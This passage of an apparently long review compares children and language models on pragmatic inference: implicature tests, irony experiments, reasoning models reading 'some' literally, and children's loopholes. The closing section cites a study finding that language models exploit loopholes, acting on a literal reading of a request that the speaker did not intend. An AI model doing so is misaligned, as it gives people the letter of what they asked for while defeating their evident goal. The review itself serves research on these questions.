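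What matters is how much a model gains from seeing the remark. Llama 3.3 70B gained 23 points on the newspaper items, which suggests that it used what it read. On the other three sets it did slightly worse with the remark than without it. A better test would include cases where the implied reading is false, so that a fixed habit could not succeed. (Whether reasoning helps models with "some" is a separate question, taken up later.)

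The models' low scores on real conversations are also hard to compare with the human figure. People rated how likely each interpretation was on a seven-point scale, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted a success when the average rating, adjusted for each person's use of the scale, was above zero. Half of the items each person saw had a follow-up that undermined the implied meaning, which made it easier for the other half to be rated above average. The models, by contrast, had to prefer "True" to "False" outright.

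Those follow-ups belong to a second test, based on Grice's observation that speakers can cancel an implicature. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers play golf near home, until one of them adds that the house is taking up their time. A model passes if it gives that interpretation a lower probability after the follow-up than before it. Because only the direction of the change counts, a tendency to answer "True" affects this test less.

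On the real conversations, people passed 92% of the time and Qwen 3 32B with reasoning passed 84%, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed only 36%. The measurement method may explain much of GPT-5.4's low score. The researchers could read exact probabilities from Qwen, but had to estimate GPT-5.4's from ten sampled answers per item. If GPT-5.4 answered "False" all ten times before the follow-up, its estimated probability of "True" was already zero and could not fall, so it failed the item even if it understood the cancellation.

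## Irony: a children's experiment rerun on language models

Irony was one of the three weakest areas for the models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2022, and children also learn it late. Listeners can often hear irony in a speaker's voice, but a written test lacks that cue. Experiments with children show how much the cue matters, and how easily an irony test can measure something other than whether a child understands irony.

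### Echoing a thought or pretending to believe it

Grice's account explains how listeners work out what an ironic speaker means, but not why anyone would say the opposite of what they mean. Two later accounts offer an explanation, and Köder and Falkum (2021) used both to plan the experiment in *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children*.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed the echoic account, argue that an ironic speaker echoes a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to herself at another time, and shows that she dismisses it. For example, someone who says "Thanks for your help!" to a person who did nothing is echoing the expectation that people help each other. This explains why irony is usually critical, since a speaker can always echo a norm that somebody has just broken. To understand an ironic remark, a child has to recognise that the speaker is voicing a thought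 she doesn't share and detect her attitude to it. This requires thinking about a thought, so the account fits the proposed link between irony and second-order theory of mind.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed the pretence account of irony in 1984. On this account, the speaker pretends to thank an unhelpful person in order to make fun of the thanks, or of anyone who would take them seriously. To understand the irony, a child has to see that the speaker is pretending. Children begin pretend play at about 18 months, so quite young children might understand some irony.

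The accounts also differ on how irony should sound. Suppose John spills wine on a new white carpet and Mary says, "Oh, that's great." If she is echoing a thought, she should keep her own tone of voice, probably flat and unimpressed. If she is pretending, she should imitate someone who is delighted. Sperber and Wilson accept that some irony involves pretence, but they think all of it involves an echo.

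### The messy room

Köder and Falkum tested 20 adults and 183 Norwegian children aged three to eight. Each participant heard 12 recorded stories with pictures. In one, a mother tells her son Emil to tidy his room. If he does, she says, "That's great! You have really tidied up!" If he leaves it in a mess, she either criticises him directly or says the same words ironically. A happy and an angry emoticon appear on the screen one second before she speaks. After she speaks, the experimenter asks whether she is feeling happy or angry inside.

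Children of every age did well on sincere praise and direct criticism. On irony, the three-year-olds scored below chance, so they tended to take the words literally rather than guess. The four- and five-year-olds scored at chance. From age six, children mostly answered correctly, and the seven- and eight-year-olds scored nearly as well as the adults.

However, a child can answer correctly without understanding irony. In all 12 stories, the parent is happy if the child in the story has done what the parent wanted and angry if not. A participant who ignored the remark and looked only at the room would get full marks. The results therefore show that cheerful words mislead three-year-olds and mostly stop misleading children at about six, but not that six-year-olds understand why the mother chose those words.

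A test that depends more on the remark may be harder. Fuchs-Kreiß and Schulze (2026), in *LEIRO*, describe a new test in which children choose an object based on what a speaker has said. In a pilot, 15 German-speaking seven-year-olds showed only limited understanding of irony compared with 13 adults. The pilot was small and mainly meant to test the method, but it is a reason not to treat six as a fixed age for understanding irony.

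Köder and Falkum also varied the kind of expectation that the child in the story broke. Some stories involved a moral norm, such as not hurting others, some a social norm, such as washing hands before a meal, and some only a parent's preference, such as wanting a child to wear a nice dress. Among the four- and five-year-olds, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high for moral norms as for the other two kinds combined. A serious breach may make it harder to believe that the parent is pleased. But the difference between moral and social norms alone was not statistically significant, and the type of norm had no effect across the whole sample. The result comes from 53 children, and Köder and Falkum call for replication.

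Eye tracking showed that the younger children, aged three to five, looked more at the angry emoticon during most of the ironic remark than during sincere praise. The difference disappeared as the remark ended, and many of the children then chose the happy face. Köder and Falkum conclude that these children notice something is wrong but give more weight to the words once they have heard them all, rather than naively mistaking irony for praise.

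The children had just seen the messy room, so a simpler explanation for their early glances at the angry face is that they expected the mother to be angry. In that case, their gaze shows that they followed the story, but it is much weaker evidence that they noticed the remark's irony.

Even adults who understand irony may give literal answers. In *Why do children take things so literally?*, Rommetveit quotes Falkum as saying that her group recruited philosophers at the University of Oslo for its irony studies, but had to stop because so many of them interpreted the remarks literally. Falkum attributes this to a "deeply philosophical mindset" rather than a failure to understand irony, and wonders whether they suspected a trick. The anecdote includes no numbers, but it illustrates how an answer can depend on what participants think the test is about.

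### How much tone of voice helps

The two accounts differ partly over the speaker's voice, so Köder and Falkum recorded the ironic remarks in a deadpan version and a parodic one, in which the speaker pretended to be happy. Each participant heard only one version. To check the recordings, the researchers played them without any story to 35 other adults, who rated how far they agreed that the speaker was being ironic, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The deadpan remarks averaged 2.05, the parodic ones 2.12 and sincere praise 4.59. The words were identical, so adults can evidently recognise irony from the voice alone.

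In the main experiment, tone of voice did not affect which emoticon participants chose. Just after the remark, adults looked more at the angry face if they had heard the deadpan version, which fits the echoic account. Children showed the opposite tendency, as the pretence account might lead us to expect, but this was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between stories.

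A follow-up used only parodic irony with children aged four to seven. Children still passed reliably only from about age six, so an exaggerated voice doesn't seem to make irony much easier for preschoolers. Those with better pretend-play skills understood more of it. This partly supports a link between irony and pretence, although these children may simply be more advanced in other ways. Second-order theory of mind contributed to understanding only among the six- and seven-year-olds.

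Other findings on children's use of tone are hard to reconcile. *The importance of intonation for children's understanding of verbal irony* (Smith and Glenwright, 2025) reviews experiments in several languages. In one, French-speaking five-year-olds showed some understanding of irony only when they heard an ironic tone, while seven-year-olds could use either tone or context. In another, English-speaking children aged 8 to 12 relied much more on tone than on context. But two other studies, one in English and one in French, concluded that eight-year-olds ignore tone.

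Researchers don't agree on what an ironic voice is, which is part of the problem. Some used a high, energetic voice and others a nasal, mocking one, and few measured the sound of their recordings. The voice also varies by language. According to Smith and Glenwright, speakers tend to lower their pitch for irony in English and German but raise it in French, Italian and Cantonese. Tone of voice can also affect how children judge a remark after they have recognised the irony. In one study, children aged five to nine rated ironic remarks as mean less often, and as funny more often, when the speaker sounded sincere.

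### From recorded stories to text

*Pragmatic Reasoning for Irony Detection With Large Language Models* (Berg, Pilán and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment on children's irony comprehension to test standard and reasoning models. The original was probably the emoticon experiment, since Falkum is an author of both studies. The models identified most of the irony but did worse in Norwegian than in English. The researchers attribute this to translation problems, so some of the errors may not reflect difficulty with irony.

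A written version of the emoticon experiment would lose the two ironic voices, so only the preceding story would distinguish sincere praise from ironic praise. Without pictures, the text would have to state that the room is still a mess. A young child has to remember the mess while listening to a cheerful sentence, but a model would have both in the text, a few words apart.

The text would have no direct counterpart to gaze either. The closest measure might be the probability a model gives to "angry" after each word of the remark, which could show whether the model, like the younger children, starts with one interpretation and ends with another.

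However, a model asked whether the mother was happy or angry could still answer from the story's outcome, the state of the room, without using her remark. A control without the remark, like the one in the implicature test described earlier, would show whether it did.

### The same sentence as a joke and as a lie

In *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Sun and Guan (2026) changed the story around a remark but kept the remark's wording the same. They wrote 14 variants of each of ten stories, 140 in all, and translated them into Chinese. In one story, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera. They often sing off key, and some of the audience whisper and chuckle. Afterwards, Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance."

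Cathy was on stage too, so Amy can expect her to see the joke. In the lie variant, Amy says the same sentence to the director, who is strict and may dismiss performers who make mistakes. Another version adds that Amy doesn't want to be blamed. Amy's opinion of the performance is the same as in the joke, but when she lies she wants her listener to believe her. The boring party example in the first section depends on the same distinction between a joke and a lie.

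The table shows the main versions of the story. The answers in the last two columns follow from the design and fit Guo and colleagues' count of stories in each category.

| Version | Does Amy think it went well? | Does she want the listener to think so? | Is she being ironic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The show goes well, and she tells Cathy | Yes | Yes | No |
| The show goes badly, and she tells Cathy | No | No | Yes |
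| The show goes badly, and she tells Bob, who missed it | No | Yes | No |
| The show goes badly, and she tells the director | No | Yes | No |

Three hundred Chinese-speaking adults each rated 14 stories on seven-point scales, while the models gave probabilities between 0 and 1 for all 140 stories. Nine models were tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The count of ten includes DeepSeek-V3.1 twice, with and without reasoning. The last column shows the score for always giving the more common correct answer.

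| Question | Adults | Models | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% | 57% |
| Does the speaker believe the situation is good? | 90.0% | 96.7% | 86% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? | 73.2% | 83.6% | 57% |
| Will the listener believe it? | 76.2% | 82.3% | 57% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to believe it? | 76.0% | 84.1% | 57% |

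The adults' 90% on the speaker's belief is only slightly better than they would have scored by always answering "no", which is correct for 120 of the 140 stories. The models' lead over the adults on the speaker's intent is more informative. The models also did better on the second-order question of what the speaker expects the listener to believe, but worse at judging whether the remark was ironic.

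Nearly all of the models' mistakes on irony were false alarms. They recognised about 99% of the ironic remarks, but also called 67% to 78% of the other remarks ironic. The adults' rates were 87% and 38%. Guo and colleagues use two standard measures to separate the ability to tell the categories apart from a general readiness to answer "ironic". If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

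$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a bias toward answering "ironic". For the adults, z(0.87) is about 1.13 and z(0.38) about −0.31, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.4 and a c of −0.41. The models' d′ ranged from 1.62 to 2.07 and their c from −1.34 to −1.64. So the models seem better than people at telling irony from other remarks, but they call remarks ironic far too often.

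The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. When the hit rate is close to 100%, a single story can change d′ considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.07 and Grok-4 scored 1.81, although their hit and false-alarm rates are the same to two decimal places. We would expect about that gap if Grok-4 missed one of the 80 ironic remarks and Gemini missed none. Combining the answers of 300 people with different standards for irony also tends to lower the human d′. The models' tendency to answer "ironic" is much clearer.

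### Do models only notice a clash?

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a conflict between the situation and the words. On this explanation, a model labels Amy's remark ironic because she called a bad performance superb, regardless of whom she is talking to. The researchers call the result "intent-irony decoupling", because the models identify the speaker's intent but don't use it to classify remarks as ironic.

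The false alarms fit this explanation well. Of the 60 remarks that were not ironic, 20 were more or less sincere and 40 were addressed to someone whom Amy, or her counterpart in another story, wanted to convince. A model that called those 40 ironic but none of the other 20 would have a false-alarm rate of 67%. Two models had exactly that rate, and the other eight results were slightly higher.

Responses to the explicit lie support the same conclusion. People's irony ratings fell by 2.21 units in the statistical analysis, and the models' fell by about 0.83. If the units are log-odds, a 90% rating would fall to about 50% for people but only to about 80% for the models. Models also called remarks ironic when they clashed only mildly with the performance. When Amy sang well and only Cathy went off key, in one solo, the models' average irony rating was as high as after a disastrous performance.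 The adults' ratings rose more gradually as the performance got worse.

But a model that noticed only the clash could not have answered the question about intent so well. In the explicit lie, the models' rating for whether the speaker wants to be believed rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models evidently distinguished a performer joking with a colleague from one deceiving her boss. In this test, the speaker never wants an ironic remark to be believed. If we inferred irony from the models' answers about intent instead of using their answers about irony, they would score about 84%, compared with 75% for adults.

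The prompt may explain why the models didn't make that connection themselves. It told them that if the literal statement differed from the speaker's true attitude, the probability of irony should be consistent with the probabilities for belief and intent. A lie also differs from the speaker's true attitude, so a model could reasonably take the instruction as a reason to rate lies as ironic. The adults were told to read each story carefully and answer the questions. Like the philosophers in Oslo, the models may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended.

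Small changes to a prompt can affect models' scores. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), researchers improved scores on implied meaning just by naming pragmatic theories in the prompt. Adding summaries of the theories helped particularly with irony. Guo and colleagues' prompt mentioned irony, which may have encouraged the models to find it, whereas the questions on which GPT-4 failed Yakura's sarcasm test did not.

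Guo and colleagues also argue that neither the echoic nor the pretence account describes how the models process irony. One reason they give is that the models' irony ratings hardly changed when Cathy predicted a superb performance before the show, which gave Amy an explicit thought to echo. But the ratings for the original story were already close to the maximum, so the added echo could hardly raise them. The researchers acknowledge this limit when they discuss quotation marks around "superb", but it applies here too. The stories with an uninformed listener are better evidence, because the ratings should have fallen there.

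The study therefore shows that these models overused the word "ironic" under this prompt, but not that they confused jokes with lies. A better test would leave out the instruction about coherence and ask whether Amy is joking with the director or trying to deceive him. If models still answered that she was joking, Guo and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

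## When "some" means "not all": children, adults and reasoning models

"Some of the students passed" suggests that others did not, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Children often accept such a sentence when "all" would also have been accurate. Many reasoning models respond similarly, and they tend to do so more when they reason for longer.

### From "some" to "not all"

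Suppose a teacher says, "Some of the students passed." A listener can get to "not all" as follows:

1. The teacher could have said, "All of the students passed." This is the stronger sentence, because if all of them passed then some did, while the reverse does not hold.
2. The stronger sentence would have been relevant and just as easy to say, so a cooperative teacher who believed it would have said it.
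3. The teacher therefore does not believe that all of them passed.
4. The teacher has marked every exam and knows whether they all passed.
5. The teacher therefore believes that not all of them passed.

If B stands for "the teacher believes that", the last three steps are

$$\neg B(\text{all}), \quad B(\text{all}) \lor B(\neg \text{all}) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\neg \text{all})$$

Step 4 is easy to overlook. A teacher who has marked only half of the exams might also say "some", and then the listener can conclude only that she doesn't know about the rest. Papafragou and Musolino (2003), in *Scalar implicatures*, quote the philosopher John Stuart Mill on this point. A parent who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, but only by assuming that the speaker knew how many there were.

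The same reasoning leads from "or" to "not both", from "might" to "not certainly", and from "started" to "did not finish".

### Children who accept the weaker word

In *When children are more logical than adults*, Noveck (2001) gave five-, seven- and nine-year-olds and adults a puzzle about a closed box whose contents matched those of one of two open boxes. One open box held a parrot and a bear, and the other held only a parrot. The closed box therefore had to contain a parrot, so it would be odd to say that there *might* be one in it. The seven- and nine-year-olds accepted the "might" sentence significantly more often than the adults did. Children reasoned competently with such words overall from age seven, so these children's answers probably did not come from a poor grasp of "might" and "must".

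Another experiment used *certains*, the French word for "some". Children aged eight and ten typically treated it as compatible with "all", while the adults' answers were mixed. Noveck concluded that children first treat weak words logically and only later become aware of what those words imply. But practice with the box puzzle could stop even adults from drawing the inference, so their answers depend partly on what they think the task is about.

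Papafragou and Musolino suspected that children had misunderstood the task. They showed 30 Greek-speaking five-year-olds and 30 adults short scenes, such as three horses all jumping over a fence. A puppet then said, "Some of the horses jumped over the fence," and the participants decided whether she had answered well. Ten children and ten adults heard sentences with "some", and the others heard sentences with "two" or "started".

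For a second experiment with 30 other children, the researchers added initial practice with a puppet who said silly things, such as calling a dog "a little animal with four legs". They also turned the stories into contests. In one, Mickey tries to throw three hoops around a pole and succeeds with all of them, and the puppet has to say how he did. The table shows how often participants rejected the weaker word.

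| Weaker word (accurate word) | Children, first experiment | Children, second experiment | Adults, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some (all) | 12.5% | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| Started (finished) | 10% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Two (three) | 65% | 90% | 100% |

The averages don't show how sharply the children differed. Of the ten who heard "some" in the second experiment, five objected all or nearly all of the time, four never objected, and one objected half of the time. The changes apparently helped some children a great deal and others not at all. We can't tell whether the practice or the contests helped, because the researchers introduced them together.

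### Why children accept it

A child can object to the puppet without inferring "not all". She saw every horse jump, so she only has to notice that "all" would have been a better word. Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, point out that judgment tasks cannot distinguish noticing this from making the full inference. They also argue that children who accept underinformative sentences notice the problem but tolerate it.

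The experiments used a cartoon caveman who was learning English. In one story, a mouse picks up all of the carrots, and the caveman says that it picked up some of them. When 20 children aged five and six had to say "right" or "wrong", they rejected only 26% of such sentences. Another 18 children heard the same sentences but rewarded the caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry. When he said "some" though "all" was true, they never gave him the huge strawberry, as a child who saw nothing wrong with "some" would have done. They gave him the big one 89% of the time and the small one 11% of the time, while false sentences with "some" nearly always earned the small one.

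This tolerance is reasonable, since contradicting an implicature is less serious than contradicting what someone literally said. Katsos and Bishop cite an experiment in which adults read "Some of John's friends are linguists" followed by either "In fact all of them are" or "In fact none of them are". The adults found the first continuation more coherent than the second, but less coherent than an ordinary continuation.

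Barner, Brooks and Bale (2011), in *Accessing the unsaid*, proposed that preschoolers fail at the first step of the derivation because they don't think of "all" as an alternative to "some". They showed four-year-olds pictures in which, for example, all three animals were reading. The children failed to reject "Only some of the animals are reading", even though "only" explicitly rules out the alternative. They did reject "Only the cat and the dog are reading", where the picture shows the animal that the sentence leaves out. So they understood "only", but did not seem to connect "some" with "all".

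Other experiments suggest that alternatives matter. In one that Papafragou and Musolino describe, children heard two puppets talk about farmers who had each cleaned a horse and a rabbit. The children overwhelmingly rewarded the puppet who said "and" rather than the one who said "or". Katsos (2017) notes in lecture slides that hearing "all" makes children more likely to draw the inference, especially if it seems relevant to the question.

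But a missing alternative cannot fully explain the caveman results. The task supplied the word "all" in some of the caveman's other sentences, and the children still accepted most of the weak sentences. They did hardly better when they could see the alternative. When a dog painted a triangle and a heart and the caveman mentioned only the triangle, they objected 31% of the time. Barner and colleagues tested children who were a year or two younger, so the missing alternative may be a problem mainly for four-year-olds, while tolerance of weak sentences may matter more at five and six.

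Tolerance cannot easily explain the results of an eye-tracking experiment in which children did not have to judge anyone. Huang and Snedeker (2009) recorded where children and adults looked as they heard instructions such as "Point to the girl with some of the socks." One girl had some of the socks and another had all of the soccer balls. "Socks" and "soccer" begin with the same sound, so for a moment only "some" distinguished the girls. Adults' gaze showed that they had used the implicature. Children's gaze suggested that they still considered the girl with all of the soccer balls a possible match, although they quickly ruled out pictures that conflicted with the literal meaning of "some".

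However, when Katsos and Bishop let 15 five-year-olds choose among four pictures at their own pace, the children picked the "some but not all" picture 83% of the time and the "all" picture only 7%. Perhaps five-year-olds can use the contrast between "some" and "all" but need more time than adults.

### What longer reasoning does to a model

Adults also need time to read "some" as "not all". Those who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer to answer than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure or while remembering something else. Some psychologists conclude that implicatures take effort, though others dispute this. If implicatures also take effort for models, those that reason for longer should read "some" as "not all" more often. On a rival account, the implicature arises by default, and a listener cancels it if the context or a check of the literal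 meaning counts against it. Longer reasoning could then make a model more literal.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested these predictions on 40 open models and seven closed ones. They kept each model's weights (the numerical values set in training) fixed and varied only how long it reasoned. In a typical item, the model reads that someone said "Some boys play" and must decide whether this person thinks that not all boys play. "Yes" counts as the pragmatic reading and "no" as the literal one.

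For each item i in a set I, let r be the share of the model's valid answers that take the pragmatic reading. The measure R is the average of these shares, and ΔR is the change in R when the model reasons:

$$R = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} r_i, \qquad \Delta R = R_{\text{reasoning}} - R_{\text{off}}$$

For example, if a model gives the pragmatic answer in two of three runs on one item and in none on another, R is one third. A negative ΔR means reasoning made the model more literal. Some models have no setting to turn reasoning off, so the researchers gave them an empty reasoning block or compared high reasoning effort with low.

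Reasoning made interpretations of "some", "or" or both significantly more literal in 30 of the 40 open models. In Qwen3-8B, on a larger set of 300 items, R for "some" fell from 38.8% to 1.1%. Among the closed models, GPT-5's pragmatic readings fell by 20.6 points for "some" and 18.8 points for "or" between minimal and high reasoning effort. The newer GPT-5.4 shifted by 20 points on "or" but hardly changed on "some".

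Chance cannot explain the count of 30. If reasoning had no effect, each word would show a significant fall about 2.5% of the time, so with two words per model, we would expect about two of the 40 models to show a fall on at least one word. But many of the 40 are versions of Qwen or derived from related models, so the 30 results are not independent.

Reasoning generally improved inferences that depend on context. In one item, someone who is thinking of changing jobs is asked, "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that work has been boring. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on indirect answers like this by 17.5 points, and on metaphors from 78.5% to 89.3%. None of the 14 models tested on indirect answers got significantly worse. Checking only what the words entail gives a definite answer for "some", but not for these replies, because they don't literally answer the question.

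The researchers also reran the test by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, in which the model judges whether an implied meaning is true or false. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's recognition of scalar implicatures from 100% to 65%, but raised its success at detecting when a speaker had cancelled one from 46% to 94%. Part of the drop may come from a weaker tendency to answer "True", since models could pass those items without being given the speaker's remark.

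### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the interpretation changes, Kou and colleagues let a model reason to the end, then cut its text after the first 32 tokens, the first 64 and so on. At each cut they closed the reasoning and made the model answer from the text that remained.

Qwen3-8B took the pragmatic reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning, and 1.1% at the end of its reasoning. In 67% of individual reasoning texts, the model gave the pragmatic answer when its reasoning was cut off at one or more early points, and the literal answer at the end. In another 31%, it gave the literal answer throughout. Random variation probably inflates the 67%, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cutoff points was enough for a text to count as having an early pragmatic answer.

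Kou and colleagues think the default-and-cancel account fits better than the idea that implicatures take effort. The late fall in pragmatic answers supports them, but the beginning of the curve is a problem for both accounts. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B preferred the literal reading, so "not all" was hardly its default, and a little reasoning made it more pragmatic, as the effort account predicts. Qwen3-32B, however, showed only the fall. The researchers also predicted that words such as "technically" would precede the switch, but they did so in only 21% of the texts where the answer changed, and the words were just as common in texts where it did not.

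The probe also cannot show what a model would have concluded at that point without the interruption. An answer forced after 128 tokens is a response to unfinished text, in which the model may have mentioned the implicature but not yet weighed it.

### Exceptions and the answer format

Two DeepSeek-V4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the other way on the yes-or-no question. The table gives ΔR in percentage points. The last two columns come from a three-option question, which asked whether, if "Some boys play" is true, "Not all boys play" must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

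| Model | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic on one question and more literal on the other. Much of its rise in pragmatic answers seems to come from saying "yes" more often, which it did even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, reasoning lowered its rate of pragmatic answers by 13 points. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a small pragmatic shift with both wordings, but not with three options. The DeepSeek-V4 models answered only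 the yes-or-no question, so we don't know whether they became more pragmatic or only more likely to say "yes".

A drift towards "no" could produce the opposite illusion. Qwen3-8B said "no" more often after reasoning even when "no" was the pragmatic answer, so the yes-or-no result partly reflects the question's wording. The same drift may exaggerate the early rise and late fall in its truncated reasoning. The three-option question has no "yes" or "no" to favour, yet 21 of 24 open models still became more literal on it for at least one of the two words. GPT-5's shift is also hard to explain by a drift towards "no", because without the speaker's sentence it answered "yes" more often as reasoning effort increased.

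The three-option question has a different weakness. The model has to judge what must be true if the first sentence is true, and "Some boys play" does not logically guarantee that some boys don't, so a model that gives the literal answer is correct. This makes the format a poor test of whether a model understands what a speaker means, though it is a useful check for bias.

### "Some" is an unusually strong case

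People draw scalar implicatures more often from certain weak words than from others. They readily infer "not all" from "some" but much less often infer "not hot" from "warm". Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. A model should therefore not draw the inference every time. If few people conclude from "The soup is warm" that it isn't hot, a model that always does so interprets the sentence differently from most people.

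This changes how we should read the scores in Cho's May 2026 study of 60 word pairs. Prompted Qwen2 models scored close to 100% in several conditions when they had to choose between "not excellent" and "excellent" after "good". Near-perfect accuracy leaves almost no room for differences between pairs. Cho therefore ordered the pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and checked whether the models' scores declined gradually along that order. Only some combinations of model and prompt showed this decline. Models also scored much higher when they compared two sentences than when they judged one alone, as children do when they choose between two puppets.

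Kou and colleagues found that reasoning affected models' responses to pairs such as "good" and "excellent" differently from their responses to "some" and "all". For pairs like "good" and "excellent", reasoning made Qwen3-8B slightly more pragmatic, raising R from 4.9% to 10.4%, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R by 41.7 points. They did not carry out a planned comparison with human rates for each pair, so we can't tell whether these increases made the models more like people.

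### The same literal answer for different reasons

Katsos and Bishop's strawberry experiment suggests a way to compare why five-year-olds and models accept "some" where "all" is true. The children in that experiment always gave less than the top reward for such sentences. Kou and colleagues asked models whether sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" were completely right, a bit wrong or completely wrong. Qwen3-8B chose one of the two lower ratings only 2.5% of the time without reasoning, and never with it, so tolerance of underinformative sentences explains the children's answers much better than the model's. The labels may account for part of the difference, since "a bit wrong" suggests a judgment about truth and a smaller strawberry does not.

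A model may also have learned to answer literally in training, which has no close parallel in the accounts of children. Without any reasoning, a base version of OLMo-3 read "some" pragmatically 76% of the time, compared with 40% after training on examples of written reasoning. In Tülu-3, the drop came with training on preferences between responses. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone left the OLMo-3 base model at 78%, so practice in mathematics, where "some" means "at least one", probably doesn't explain the drop. A Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning became more pragmatic, rising from 41% to 86%.

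A more promising parallel is that children and models may both misunderstand the task. Children objected much more often after Papafragou and Musolino showed them what kind of answer they wanted. Kou and colleagues tried something similar by starting a model's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of pragmatic readings of "some" rose from 1.3% to 44.9%, while a neutral sentence of the same length raised it only to 11.5%. That model could evidently produce the pragmatic reading but usually did not. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, which reached 12.8%.

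In some sentences, the literal reading is the right one. Papafragou and Musolino give the example "Every dwarf who chose a banana or a strawberry received a jewel," which does not imply that a dwarf who chose both received no jewel. Similarly, an assistant told that "some of the tests failed" should allow for the possibility that they all did if the speaker has seen only the first few results. The next section covers how a listener who understands the implicature can use the literal reading to sidestep a request.

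A listener should therefore adjust to what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every case or only some of them. A panel of annotators judged 24 of these and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything, and fine whenever she had not. Most models hardly distinguished the two. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave the pragmatic reading only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge. gpt-oss-120b was the exception, with a gap of 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort. This narrowing is better evidence than a fall in R alone that longer reasoning can harm pragmatic competence, because the model became worse at telling when the inference was justified.

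## Loopholes: understanding a request and sidestepping it

A listener can also take a sentence literally on purpose. For example, a mother sees a messy bedroom and tells her daughter, "When I come back, I don't want to see anything on the floor." The girl wants to keep playing, so she piles her toys on the bed. She has done what her mother said, but she knows her mother meant something else. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) uses the term "loophole" for acting on a possible reading of a request that the speaker did not intend.

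A child who honestly believes that toys belong on the bed has only misunderstood. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, take from a later study by Bridgers, Peng Qian and others (2025) a list of four abilities that a real loophole requires:

1. The listener represents her own goal. The girl wants her toys within reach.
2. She infers the speaker's goal. Her mother wants a tidy room.
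3. She sees that the two goals conflict.
4. She notices that the words are ambiguous. A heap of toys on the bed is not "on the floor".

Most of the story tests given to models measure only the second ability.

### When children start using loopholes

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents read a definition with examples, and over 90% could then tell a loophole from a plain refusal in two short stories. Parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes. On average, the behaviour began at 5.6 years, was most frequent at 7.4 and stopped at 9.3. Many of the examples depended on a single word. One child, told to "do some reading", read a sentence, and another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different one.

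The average age at which children stop using loopholes is probably too low, because it comes only from the 62 children who had already stopped. Another 191 were still using them, and some may continue for years. In *Flirting with resistance*, a study in which children describe how they resist their parents, a 13-year-old told to vacuum the living room vacuumed only where people walked most.

The starting age is uncertain for a different reason, which is that a loophole and an honest mistake can look identical. A few parents reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think these children had misunderstood. The resemblance also makes loopholes useful to children, who can claim they misunderstood. This excuse becomes less believable as a child gets older, which may be one reason the behaviour declines.

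### Less trouble than refusing

To find out what a child gains by using a loophole, Bridgers and colleagues wrote nine stories based on the parents' examples. Each had three endings, in which the child complied, refused or used a loophole. Fifty-five adults, answering on a scale from 0 to 3, expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than a refusal and to upset the parent 0.68 points less. They also expected the parent to find a loophole funnier than compliance or refusal.

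Children make a similar distinction. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), 78 children aged four to ten rated how much trouble each response would cause on a four-point scale. They rated loopholes 0.39 points below refusal and 1.82 points above compliance, and so treated them as much closer to disobeying than to obeying. In an earlier pilot with 20 children, the gap between loopholes and refusal appeared to widen with age, but the larger study found no effect of age.

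The ratings suggest when a loophole is worth the risk. Suppose a child chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$U(a) = v(a) - w\,t(a)$$

where v is what the action is worth to her before any consequences, t is the trouble she expects, and w is how much she minds each point of trouble. A loophole beats compliance if it is worth at least 1.82w more to her, and it beats refusal if it is worth at most 0.39w less. Both conditions can hold only if the loophole preserves more than 82% of what she would gain by refusing (1.82 divided by 2.21). Moving the toys to the bed probably qualifies, since it takes a minute and she can keep playing. This treats trouble as the only cost, which is a simplification.

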